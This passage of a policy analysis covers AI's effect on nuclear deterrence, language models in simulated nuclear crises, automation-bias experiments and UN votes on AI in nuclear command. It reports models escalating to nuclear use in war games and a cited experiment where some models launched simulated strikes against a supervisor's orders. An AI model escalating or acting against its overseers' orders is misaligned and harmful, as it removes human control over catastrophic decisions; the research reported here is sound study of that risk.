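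Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the idea in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, arguing that states could carry out their threats because data centres are large, hot and hard to bury, and the supply chains for advanced chips are fragile. They think it is most important to deter AI research that machines conduct on their own, because it could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. They want governments to specify which steps would provoke which response, and to let each other verify what they are building.

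Their critics attack different parts of the argument. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) says that states would struggle to see how far a rival had got. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND warn of attacks based on bad intelligence. They also doubt that the threat would deter anyone, because a country would lose about as much by stopping its programme as by having a rival wreck it. David Abecassis argues that automated research could finish within days or weeks, before anyone could react. Peter Wildeford, who wrote *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, and Oscar Delaney question whether one country could get so far ahead.

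Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make a race dangerous with or without their scheme, and that most forecasts leave months or years to respond. Their point about the race is reasonable, but it doesn't show that threats would make it less dangerous. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that stability would require each side to have enough visibility and ability to sabotage, and that states could increase both. In practice, the United States and China would have to tolerate deep intrusion into their most valuable companies.

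The case for sabotaging a rival's AI early is strong only if the rival could quickly turn a better model into a disarming force, or if leaders think it could. If doing so would take years of building satellites and interceptors, a lagging country can respond with decoys, more launchers and quieter submarines, and has less reason to bomb a data centre on a nuclear power's soil.

### Outside the promise of human control

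The Lima sentence does not cover a model that finds launchers in satellite images, a drone that trails a submarine or software that guides an interceptor. Suppose an AI system locates ten Chinese launchers during a war over Taiwan, and an American president personally orders a conventional strike that destroys them. A human has made every decision and nobody has used a nuclear weapon, yet China has lost part of its deterrent. China's leader might then put the remaining missiles on higher alert or prepare to launch on warning, which would also be human decisions.

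The danger comes from what each side can do to the other's forces, so a stricter rule about launch would not help. A ban on attacking command systems would protect those systems but leave the launchers exposed. Limiting the hunt for launchers and submarines would address the problem more directly. Stefanick cites a suggestion that Washington limit anti-submarine operations against China's missile submarines. Because Chinese attack submarines use the same waters, this would mean giving up some advantage in a conventional war. CSIS suggests short-range interceptors that can protect American missile silos but not cities. They would help American missiles survive without weakening a Chinese retaliatory strike on cities.

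## Simulated nuclear crises with language models and human players

AI can also affect a crisis through the advice it gives. A leader with minutes to respond to a warning will want to know what the enemy may do next. Staff may ask a language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text that can answer questions and draft options. Armed forces already use AI to support decisions in war. The US military used Anthropic's model Claude during its raid on Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, according to Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes how US Central Command reportedly used another system, Maven, to get targeting information to commanders within minutes during the war against Iran.

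To study AI in nuclear decisions, some researchers put language models into simulated crises and record the models' choices, while others measure how often people accept a machine's mistakes.

### Payne's 21 games

The experiment that drew the most attention is by Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

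The two models moved simultaneously. On every turn, each assessed the situation, predicted the other side's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional attack to a nuclear strike on the enemy's capital and cities. Nine games could last up to 40 turns, while the other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns.

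At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for military targets on or near the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. A model threatened to strike cities in about three-quarters of them. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was returning its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up about 7 percent of all choices. Opponents de-escalated after 25 percent of all nuclear-level moves, including threats, and after only 18 percent of those that reached tactical use or beyond.

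The 95 percent figure is easy to misread because it counts games, not choices. An average game contained about 31 choices. If each had an independent 9 percent chance of being a nuclear strike, the chance of at least one strike in a game would be

1 − 0.91³¹ ≈ 0.95

Even the most aggressive model used nuclear weapons in at most 11 percent of its actions, according to *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong. A model that usually recommends restraint could still bring about nuclear use if a crisis went on long enough and the leader always followed its advice. This reasoning treats the choices within a game as independent, which is a simplification.

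GPT-5.2 changed the most when games had a deadline. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons in only one game and lost all four of its games against other models. With a deadline, it used them in all eight games and won six. Payne concedes that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario, since the deadline games included scenarios in which a state faced destruction. The result still matters for nuclear command because a decision to launch on warning always has a deadline, and a model that seems cautious in tests without one may be less cautious under time pressure.

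Forecasting an opponent's moves is closer to an adviser's work than deciding to launch weapons is. Payne scored every action on a scale that rises to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. Claude's forecasts fell within 50 points of the opponent's actual move 66 percent of the time, GPT-5.2's 59 percent and Gemini's 51 percent. But between 6 and 11 percent of each model's forecasts were at least 200 points too low, which is the distance between a nuclear test and a nuclear strike on a military target. In one game, Gemini noted GPT-5.2's record of bluffing and predicted an all-out conventional attack, just before GPT-5.2 chose multiple nuclear strikes.

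### Rules that favoured escalation

Payne's rules help explain these results. On each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. A side that conceded therefore lost ground unless the other side conceded at least as much. Threats against cities also scored no higher than ordinary nuclear threats until a player had used a nuclear weapon, so a player that wanted its gravest threats to score higher had a reason to use a small weapon first. The models saw descriptions of their options but not the scores, though they could learn from the result of each turn.

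The instructions also encouraged escalation. In the scenario about a feared first strike, Payne told the models that success "requires decisive nuclear action". In another he wrote that, with the regime facing destruction, "all options must be considered". He also gave one of the two leaders a high tolerance for risk and a taste for dramatic gestures, so a model that played this leader boldly was following his instructions.

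To imitate the confusion of war, Payne's program sometimes replaced a nuclear-level choice with one that was one to three steps more extreme. The chance of this was 5 to 15 percent each time. The LessWrong critique counts 46 such accidents and objects that Payne included them in his totals for the models' behaviour. Accidents caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars, after GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action. Payne reports this, although elsewhere in the paper he describes GPT-5.2 as willing to choose all-out war. Gemini chose the third war deliberately, in the scenario where the instructions urged a first strike.

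Payne anticipated some of this criticism. He argues that the Cold War setting did not determine the outcome, because every model played both sides and the same scenarios produced very different behaviour. This is good evidence that the models differ, but it doesn't show how often any of them would use nuclear weapons under rules that rewarded compromise.

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) make the broader criticism that games between models provide data about models, not about how people would behave. Both study nuclear crises through war games with human players. They also find the escalation unsurprising because the classic texts of nuclear strategy focus on threats and resolve, governments overstate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, and officials' private doubts rarely reach the training data. This explanation is plausible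 but incomplete, since models that have presumably learned from many of the same texts behave quite differently.

Panda and Reddie are right that Payne's games are weak evidence about human leaders, but this matters less when the question is what a machine would advise. Payne told Axios that nobody was "giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos" but that models were already "advising and shaping the discussion of human strategists". In *Shall we play a game?*, Payne (2026) also expects armed forces to use models soon in combat decisions well below the nuclear level. But his models played leaders trying to win, and a staff officer would normally give a model a narrower task.

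### Asking models for a recommendation

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment that comes closer to that situation. Specialists wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation and the rest on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, varied which country was making the decision and sometimes added sentences that raised the stakes, producing 9,514 prompts. Eight American and Chinese models answered each prompt five times, for about 380,000 answers in all.

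In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. They almost never recommended nuclear use. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did, and the highest rate, Gemini 3.1 Pro's, was 1.9 percent. Nuclear threats were much more common. The share of answers that recommended either a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM. Both models are Chinese, so the country where a model was built is a poor guide to how escalatory it is.

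The models also often changed their answers when given the same prompt again. A model gave the same recommendation all five times on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. On 24 percent, a model's five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. DeepSeek, which China's armed forces use for non-combat support, was the least consistent, mixing the two on 42 percent of prompts. Gemini was the most consistent, but it also recommended nuclear use most often.

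The country a model was advising affected its recommendations more than added sentences about national survival and a possible nuclear strike. Models recommended a nuclear option in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. The rate for China was just below Britain's. Jensen and colleagues do not call these differences bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. In a smaller set of answers that they read closely, a quarter of those advising China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Adding the sentences about survival and a nuclear strike raised the rate of nuclear recommendations by up to eight percentage points, but had no clear effect on most models.

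Jensen and colleagues tested their list of options by adding "None of the above" to some prompts. In the escalation scenarios, models chose it 19 percent of the time. In arms control, where the only other choices were to cooperate or not, they chose it in 14 of 24 answers and proposed conditional cooperation in all 14. Two models had refused to cooperate about 70 percent of the time in the main test, and some of those refusals may reflect the lack of a middle option. The researchers also stress that they have no expert answers to compare with the models' answers and that a multiple-choice question does not reproduce how an official would use a model.

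Wording had a much larger effect in an experiment by Rian Touchent of the Sorbonne and the French research institute INRIA. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Touchent asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country on the last move of a game against an opponent without nuclear weapons. He told the models that their leaders expected them to win and that a launch would bring victory without retaliation. The prompts varied the country's position (losing, level or comfortably ahead) and the language (English, Japanese, French or Portuguese), with 30 runs for each combination.

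Five of the models launched in most runs, regardless of language. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched less often, and its decisions varied with the language. When its country was already winning, it launched in 40 percent of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. When the two sides were level, it launched in 93 percent of the English runs and 17 percent of the Japanese ones.

A follow-up test suggested that the language of the model's reasoning mattered more than the language of the question. In the winning scenario, with an English prompt, Claude's launch rate rose from 40 to 93 percent when it was also told to reason in English, but was 37 percent when it was told to reason in Japanese. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons reflects more of the memory of their victims, though he could not inspect the training data to check. He did not test Chinese, and Jensen and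 colleagues used only English, so neither experiment shows how a model would advise a Chinese officer working in Chinese.

GPT-5.2 took part in all three experiments, so its results show how much depends on the set-up:

| Experiment | GPT-5.2's task | How often it used or recommended using nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | recommend one of five options to a named country | under 2% of answers |
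| Payne, no deadline | lead a fictional power for up to 40 turns | in one game |
| Payne, with a deadline | lead a fictional power for 12 to 20 turns | in all eight games |
| Touchent | advise a country that is expected to win and faces no retaliation | 93–100% of runs |

The rows measure different things, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but they make it hard to call GPT-5.2 either restrained or reckless. Developers also replace models quickly. Payne's February 2026 paper used Claude Sonnet 4, and six months later the other two experiments used versions 4.5 and 4.6. A military would have to test the exact version it used, with its own instructions and documents, and repeat the test after every update.

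### Earlier experiments

Researchers had found similar patterns in older models. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had models run eight invented nations while another model worked out the consequences of their actions. The choices ranged from trade deals and messages to cyberattacks and nuclear strikes. All five models tended to escalate early, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. Peaceful actions were more common than violent ones, but most models occasionally made an extreme move. Jensen and colleagues note that the escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* also describes a 2025 experiment in which some of 12 later models launched simulated nuclear strikes against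 a supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not remove the problem.

Most of these experiments have no human players, but *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth, Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues, compared models with national security experts in a war game about a crisis between the United States and China. There were 214 experts, according to *Did Kenneth Payne's nuclear AI study fuel a credibility crisis for Anthropic?*, a self-published critique that faults Payne's own study for having no human players. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when the scenario changed. Payne adds that the models did not vary their play much to suit different opponents. The game had no nuclear options, so it is better evidence about how a crisis might start than about how it might turn nuclear.

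### How people treat a machine's advice

Dangerous advice does harm only if somebody acts on it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested whether people act on advice, using 9,000 adults in nine countries, including urban residents of China and Russia. Participants looked at aircraft for a few seconds and used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether each was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly chose whether the recommendation was right.

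People who knew the least about AI were slightly more inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among those with a little knowledge and levelled off among those with the most. A short introduction to AI might therefore make an official more likely to accept its mistakes, although the experiment compared people with different backgrounds rather than training anyone.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They looked at the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's answer for themselves. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of these trials, against 9.0 percent for the civilians. For the subset of these trials where the AI was wrong, the predicted rates were about 8 percent for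 cadets and 18 percent for civilians, after adjusting for age, sex, skill and attitudes to AI.

This is encouraging evidence that military education can help, but it does not make human review safe enough for nuclear warning. The cadets' rate of about 8 percent is far closer to one missed error in ten than to one in 100, the two cases used earlier to illustrate Saltini and Pan's method. Because the rate comes from judging aircraft pictures, it should not be used directly in a calculation about missile attack.

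The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested. Kahn and colleagues consider this trust well judged. In real life a tested system usually deserves more confidence, but in this experiment the description was uninformative because an adviser described as tested was wrong as often as one described as still in training. An officer who hears that a warning model has passed its tests may trust it in the very conditions the tests could not reproduce.

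People also reject good advice. Both cadets and civilians kept their own answer after a correct AI recommendation in about 45 percent of trials, though Kahn and colleagues concede that this measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in a first answer. They cite the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew overrode a combat system that had correctly identified the plane as civilian. A rule that simply told officers to doubt machines would also lead to deaths.

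People make more errors of automation bias when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies, according to a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera that Kahn and colleagues cite. A good early-warning system would be right on nearly every ordinary day, so its operators would get little practice in catching its mistakes.

The cadets were about 22 years old, had volunteered for a little course credit and faced none of the pressure of a real attack. The experiment also could not measure what happens when a machine fails to raise an alarm and people do nothing. Senior officers might do better because of their experience, or worse because they know less about AI. Kahn and colleagues want to test both older officers and teams. They also cite Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow, who found that military participants trusted AI in theory but had a "conservative understanding"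 of how people should use and oversee it.

### What a person at the last step can catch

These experiments give reasons to doubt that a person who is involved only at the final step can catch bad advice. They do not show that AI advice makes nuclear war more likely, because none of them gave officials a model's advice in a nuclear crisis and measured whether the officials escalated.

Suppose a staff officer asks a model once how to respond to a Chinese missile alert, and it recommends a nuclear threat. Asked four more times, it would have recommended conventional pressure each time. The president sees one confidently worded paragraph, has six minutes to decide, and agrees. A human made the decision, which satisfies the Lima sentence, but neither the president nor the officer knows that the recommendation was partly a matter of chance. Running the question many times and reporting the spread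 of answers would reveal this, as would testing the model beforehand with different wordings and deadlines. Only people working earlier in the process have time for either, which is a reason to prefer rules that also cover those earlier steps, as the American promise of 2022 does.

Adding people helps only if they check different things. If three officers each had an 8 percent chance of accepting a false assessment, and judged it independently, all three would accept it about once in 2,000 times (0.08³ ≈ 0.0005). If they all read the same fluent summary from a model, their errors would tend to coincide, and the chance of all three accepting it could be close to 8 percent. At least one of them would need to look at the original sensor data before seeing the model's conclusion.

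*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* raises a different possibility, that an AI could check or veto a human decision to escalate but never start or escalate a conflict itself. A veto would be hard to reconcile with the Lima sentence, because a machine that could block a president's order would share control of the decision. It could also block retaliation, on which deterrence depends. An AI that only argued against a launch would leave the president in control, though officials would still need to know how often the same model would give the opposite advice if asked again.

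## International votes and declarations on military AI, 2023 to 2026

Other states have tried to write rules that also cover the steps before a nuclear decision. Between 2023 and 2026 they produced summit declarations and UN resolutions on military AI, and in December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command. The United States wrote or supported most of the early texts and opposed the later ones. China endorsed the first summit's text but not those of later summits, and at the UN it abstained on the texts it disliked.

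### The American declaration and the summits

In February 2023 the Netherlands hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, or REAIM, in The Hague. About 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed its "call to action", which asked states to use military AI responsibly and within international law. The call contained no commitment on nuclear weapons. It did not require either country to change a weapon or a procedure, which probably explains why both could accept it.

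At the same summit, the United States launched its own text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. In the first version, states were to keep "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had jointly made that promise in 2022, and the declaration could extend it to other states.

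The United States removed the sentence on nuclear weapons from its declaration before publishing a revised version in November 2023 for other governments to endorse. The most likely reason is that almost none of those governments had nuclear weapons, so the sentence did not apply to them. But its removal left the main American text on military AI with no mention of the technology's most dangerous use. By late 2024, nearly 60 states, including the United States, had endorsed the declaration, but China had not.

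Some of the remaining provisions would help in nuclear command. Under the declaration, senior officials should oversee military AI whose failure could have serious consequences. Militaries should test systems for clearly defined uses, train operators to guard against automation bias, and be able to switch off a system that does not behave as intended. All of this would apply to a model that sorts radar tracks for a warning centre. But the declaration is voluntary, and nobody checks whether the states that endorsed it comply.

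South Korea hosted the second summit in Seoul in September 2024. About 60 governments, including the United States, Britain and France, endorsed the summit's "blueprint for action", which repeated the nuclear sentence almost word for word. China sent a delegation but declined to sign it.

At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed the final declaration, which set out principles such as human responsibility for AI weapons, clear chains of command and thorough testing. The United States had changed its position and did not endorse it, and neither did China. Both had signed the text in The Hague because it required very little. The A Coruña principles were not much more demanding, so the change has more to do with the governments, above all the American one, than with the wording.

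### The general resolutions of 2024 and 2025

The Netherlands and South Korea also took the subject to the UN General Assembly, where every member state has a vote. In December 2024 the Assembly adopted their first resolution, 79/239, which affirmed that international law applies to military AI and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. The United States voted for it.

A year later the same sponsors proposed a follow-up, under which states would meet informally in Geneva to discuss the Secretary-General's report, existing proposals for rules and possible next steps. The Assembly adopted it by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi voted against it. China neither opposed it nor abstained.

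The American delegation said the resolution risked leading to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over a critical technology. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes this objection and links it to Trump's aim of winning a race for global dominance in AI and to the technology industry's claim that even mild international controls would hold back advanced models.

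Three days of informal talks are far from centralised control, so the American argument makes more sense as an objection to where the process might lead. The Assembly had asked for opinions in 2024 and for a meeting in 2025, and it had put "next steps" on that meeting's agenda. A government that doesn't want a treaty has some reason to object early. But the United States could have abstained, or attended the meeting and argued against a treaty there. By voting no, it joined Russia against a text that two American allies, South Korea and the Netherlands, had written.

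Despite the opposition, governments and non-governmental organisations met in Geneva on 15–17 June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes the meeting as the first UN discussion of its kind. The resolution also asked the UN's disarmament office to summarise the talks for the Assembly's autumn session.

### Mexico's resolution on nuclear command

Mexico drafted the nuclear resolution, 80/23, and introduced it in the autumn of 2025 with Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta. Ten more states joined as sponsors, including Brazil, Indonesia and Ireland. None of the 16 has nuclear weapons or belongs to NATO, though Kazakhstan is a military ally of Russia.

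Mexico softened its draft to win votes, and two of its supporters disagreed about the revised text. In the United Nations' transcript of the speeches after the vote, *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), Switzerland praised Mexico for making the text better focused and more balanced. Egypt regretted that the text had lost much of its ambition on disarmament, and complained that the nuclear-weapon states had "still elected to turn their back" after Mexico's genuine attempts to accommodate them.

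The final text appears in the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). A preamble gives the reasons, and four numbered paragraphs contain the Assembly's requests and decisions:

1. The Assembly "demands" that, until states have eliminated nuclear weapons, humans keep control and oversight of NC3 systems, including those that use AI.
2. It urges nuclear-weapon states that have not done so to publish policies affirming this control and putting it into practice. The policies should also rule out systems that "autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". States may report on these measures voluntarily, without prejudice to their national security.
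3. It stresses the urgent need for common understandings and confidence-building measures, which states should develop in existing disarmament bodies and treaty meetings.
4. It puts the subject on the Assembly's agenda for the following year.

The resolution is not legally binding, although it uses the word "demands". The Assembly can state what most governments expect, but it cannot require a nuclear power to redesign a warning centre.

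### How far the resolution reaches

The Assembly's demand in the opening paragraph covers much more than the Lima sentence. If a Chinese warning centre used a model to merge satellite and radar data into a single assessment, and officers passed that assessment to Xi, China would satisfy the Lima sentence as long as Xi made the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Assembly's demand would also require people to control and oversee the model, because warning is part of nuclear command, control and communications. It would apply to a maintenance program inside that system too.

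At each step, however, the Assembly's demand may be weaker than the American promise of 2022. That promise requires a human in the loop for every critical action, whereas the Assembly asks for control and oversight of systems and defines neither term. An officer who reviewed a model's errors once a month and could switch it off would exercise some control and oversight without approving any warnings. Switzerland voted for the resolution but similarly criticized it for not addressing what is particular about human control of nuclear weapons.

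The request for published policies is addressed to "nuclear-weapon States", the Non-Proliferation Treaty's term for the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have nuclear weapons but fall outside the definition, so they could argue that the request does not apply to them.

Among the five, the United States would have had to change less than China to meet the resolution, because its 2022 promise already covered the warning stage, while China had no public policy on how people should control AI in early warning. The resolution would therefore have put more pressure on China, yet China abstained and the United States voted against it.

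In the preamble, the Assembly took note of the Lima statement and urged other states to make "similar explicit declarations". It also took note of the promise by Britain and France to keep humans involved in all critical actions. The United States had joined them in that wider promise, but the preamble credits it only with the Lima wording. Three of the four governments that the Assembly had cited as examples voted against the text.

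### The votes

The First Committee, where all UN members can vote, considers disarmament resolutions before they go to the full General Assembly. It approved Mexico's draft on 31 October 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The nine opponents were the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

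The committee also voted separately on two paragraphs, and the country lists in the UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) help show what states objected to. The committee voted 94 to 8, with 47 abstentions, to keep a preamble paragraph on the technical limits of AI, which mentions malfunctions, intrusion, biases and hallucinations (confident but false output). It voted 101 to 7, with 43 abstentions, to keep the decision to discuss the subject again in 2026. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against both paragraphs, and China abstained on both.

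Switzerland abstained on the passage on AI's limits and gave the clearest technical reason for doubting it. It said that malfunction, exploitation and intrusion are risks of digital systems in general, and that the wording might imply that an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident. The first point is fair, since a faulty chip caused the American false alarm of 1980 without any AI. But machine learning adds problems of its own, such as confident errors that are hard to trace, and the passage mentions those too.

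Japan, Canada and Belgium abstained on the resolution as a whole but voted to return to the subject in 2026. The nuclear powers that voted no were thus opposing even another debate. Washington had a possible procedural argument, because in the same session it asked the committee to take up recurring nuclear resolutions every two or three years instead of annually. But it directed that request mainly at texts that seldom change, and Mexico's was new.

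States did not vote separately on the paragraph that demands human control. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the committee, lists the United States, Britain, France and Russia as the states that requested votes on the resolution or its paragraphs (*Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025*, 2025). They could have requested a separate vote on that paragraph and supported it, as states often do when they like part of a text. Without such a vote, their votes against the whole resolution do not show whether they reject the principle of human control.

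### The reasons they gave

France delivered a joint explanation for itself, Britain and the United States. According to a January 2026 commentary by Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani of RSIS, the three governments said they could not support the resolution because it did not reflect the possible benefits of AI for nuclear command, control and communications.

The complaint is accurate. In the preamble, the Assembly recognises that AI could help to verify disarmament and make it more transparent, but it mentions no benefit for NC3 itself, where AI might detect an intruder in a warning network or predict when a radio will fail. The US Congress had welcomed uses of this kind a year earlier. Even Switzerland thought the Assembly could have said more about how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war.

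Yet the text's omission of AI's benefits does not fully explain a vote against it. Japan also said it was weighing AI's opportunities against its risks and wanted a better balance between them, but it praised Mexico's revisions, asked to continue the discussion and abstained. Although China's reasons were similar to those of the other nuclear-weapon states, according to RSIS, it also abstained, while the three Western powers voted against.

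Russia had a different objection, that the subject was premature for the General Assembly because the nuclear-weapon states had not yet discussed it among themselves. In practice this would let five governments decide when the other 188 could discuss a danger that affects all of them, and any of the five could delay that discussion by staying out of the earlier one. Russia does have a point about expertise, since states without nuclear weapons know little about how NC3 works, but they can debate whether people should check warnings without knowing classified technical details.

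Pakistan objected that the text covered only NC3 and left out other ways in which AI and nuclear weapons interact. It also thought Mexico had overlooked how much nuclear-armed states differ in how they manage these systems and what they disclose. The objection about scope is strong, because a model that finds mobile launchers can make nuclear war more likely without being part of any country's NC3, and nothing in the resolution would limit it. Egypt, which voted the other way, made a similar point, saying that AI posed real risks across the whole life cycle of nuclear weapons.

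### Where Washington and Beijing stood

The United States and China took the following positions on these texts. "No objection" means that a state neither voted against a resolution nor abstained.

| Text | Subject | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague call to action, February 2023 | military AI; no nuclear commitment | endorsed | endorsed |
| Political Declaration, first version, February 2023 | military AI; human control of actions critical to nuclear use | wrote it | did not endorse |
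| Political Declaration, revised, November 2023 | military AI; nuclear sentence removed | wrote it | did not endorse |
| Seoul blueprint, September 2024 | military AI; nuclear sentence restored | endorsed | declined |
| General resolution 79/239, December 2024 | military AI | in favour | no objection |
| General resolution 80/58, December 2025 | military AI; talks in Geneva | against | no objection |
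| Autonomous weapons resolution, December 2025 | weapons that select and attack targets themselves | against | abstained |
| Resolution 80/23, December 2025 | human control and oversight of NC3 | against | abstained |
| A Coruña declaration, February 2026 | principles for military AI | declined | declined |

China's record has changed less than America's. It accepts general texts and avoids specific ones, especially those that could restrict a system it is building. Abstaining lets Beijing avoid an obligation without appearing to reject human control. But this is hard to reconcile with China's call, in its white paper of November 2025, for the United Nations to lead in making such rules. Within days or weeks of that call, Beijing abstained on the first UN text about AI in nuclear command. It had already abstained in committee on the proposal to discuss the subject again.

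The American reversal weakens the United States' case against China. In May 2024, the United States was urging China and Russia to match its promise of human control. Eighteen months later, it voted with Russia against a resolution demanding human control, while China abstained. American officials can distinguish the principle of human control from the text of the resolution, but Chinese diplomats can now answer any American complaint by pointing to the vote.

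### Rivalry or a nuclear club

One explanation for this record is that rivalry blocks the norm, because each power refuses rules that might help the other and smaller states side with them. Another is that the nuclear-armed states, despite their quarrels, share an interest in stopping anyone else from making rules for their weapons. Mennesson and Harjani lean towards the second explanation. They argue that even non-binding resolutions can create expectations, and that the nuclear-weapon states wanted to guard against this.

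The vote against Mexico's resolution did not follow the lines of great-power rivalry. The United States, Britain and France voted against it alongside Russia and North Korea, and China did not join them. A vote on the same day did reflect that rivalry. The Assembly adopted a Japanese resolution on steps towards a world without nuclear weapons, with China, Russia, North Korea, Iran and Nicaragua voting against it and no American ally doing so.

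The votes of the nine nuclear-armed states on the three AI resolutions of December 2025 fit the idea of a club better:

| State | Nuclear command | Military AI in general | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea | against | against | against |
| Britain, France | against | no objection | no objection |
| China | abstained | no objection | abstained |
| India, Pakistan | abstained | no objection | no objection |

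None of the nine nuclear-armed states supported the resolution on AI in nuclear command. Of the 162 other states that voted, 118 supported it, or about 73 percent. Britain and France did not object to UN work on military AI, or even on autonomous weapons, and voted against only the nuclear command resolution.

We can infer less from the American vote, because the Trump administration opposed other texts in 2025 that had little opposition. It cast the only vote in committee against one on confidence-building in Central Africa, and only North Korea joined it in opposing one on young people and disarmament. It may therefore have had no special objection to Mexico's resolution. It is hard to know how a different administration would have voted, but the joint explanation with Britain and France suggests that at least some of the American reasons were not peculiar to Trump.

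His administration's general dislike of UN rules for AI also explains the US vote against the general resolution better than rivalry or nuclear status does. The United States was a nuclear power and a rival of China both when it voted yes in 2024 and when it voted no in 2025. Rivalry may have mattered indirectly, if officials feared that any controls would slow America in its race with China. But China did not object to the text, so Washington was not blocking a Chinese success or answering a Chinese refusal.

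The 29 NATO members other than the United States, Britain and France all abstained on Mexico's resolution in committee, as did Japan and South Korea. These countries rely on American nuclear weapons for protection and seem to have been unwilling either to oppose the United States or to reject the resolution's principle. Australia relies on the same protection but voted in favour, so an American ally could support the text.

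A comparison with the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons outright, suggests that Mexico's softer approach reduced opposition. The Assembly's annual resolution supporting the treaty passed the same day by 119 votes to 45, with 12 abstentions. Mexico's text had almost as many supporters but only nine opponents. Japan moved from a no on the treaty resolution to an abstention on Mexico's, and Switzerland moved from an abstention to a yes. Mexico did not win over any nuclear-armed state, but few other governments voted against its text.

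The main difficulty for the idea of a club is that the United States, Britain and France endorsed a sentence on nuclear weapons in Seoul, in a text they shared with dozens of states that have none. That sentence repeated their own wording almost exactly. Mexico's resolution used new wording, gave AI's dangers more space than its benefits, invited voluntary reports on how states apply the rule and put the subject on the next year's agenda. The three governments apparently accept other states repeating their rule but object when others rewrite it and ask how they are carrying it out.

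Rivalry still explains part of the record. China stayed out of the American declaration and the Seoul blueprint, both of which contained or had contained language that Washington was pressing it to accept. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, attributes the limits of resolution 80/23 to rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states. That divide explains much more of the vote itself than rivalry does. Rivalry matters more for what happens next, because the states that resist Mexico's rule could still agree on a rule of their own, and distrust makes that harder.

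### The same disputes in 2026

In December 2025, the Assembly placed AI in nuclear command on the agenda for the session that opened in September 2026. The nuclear powers could not block this by voting no, because the Assembly decides by majority. However, the states that a majority decision concerns most can ignore it.

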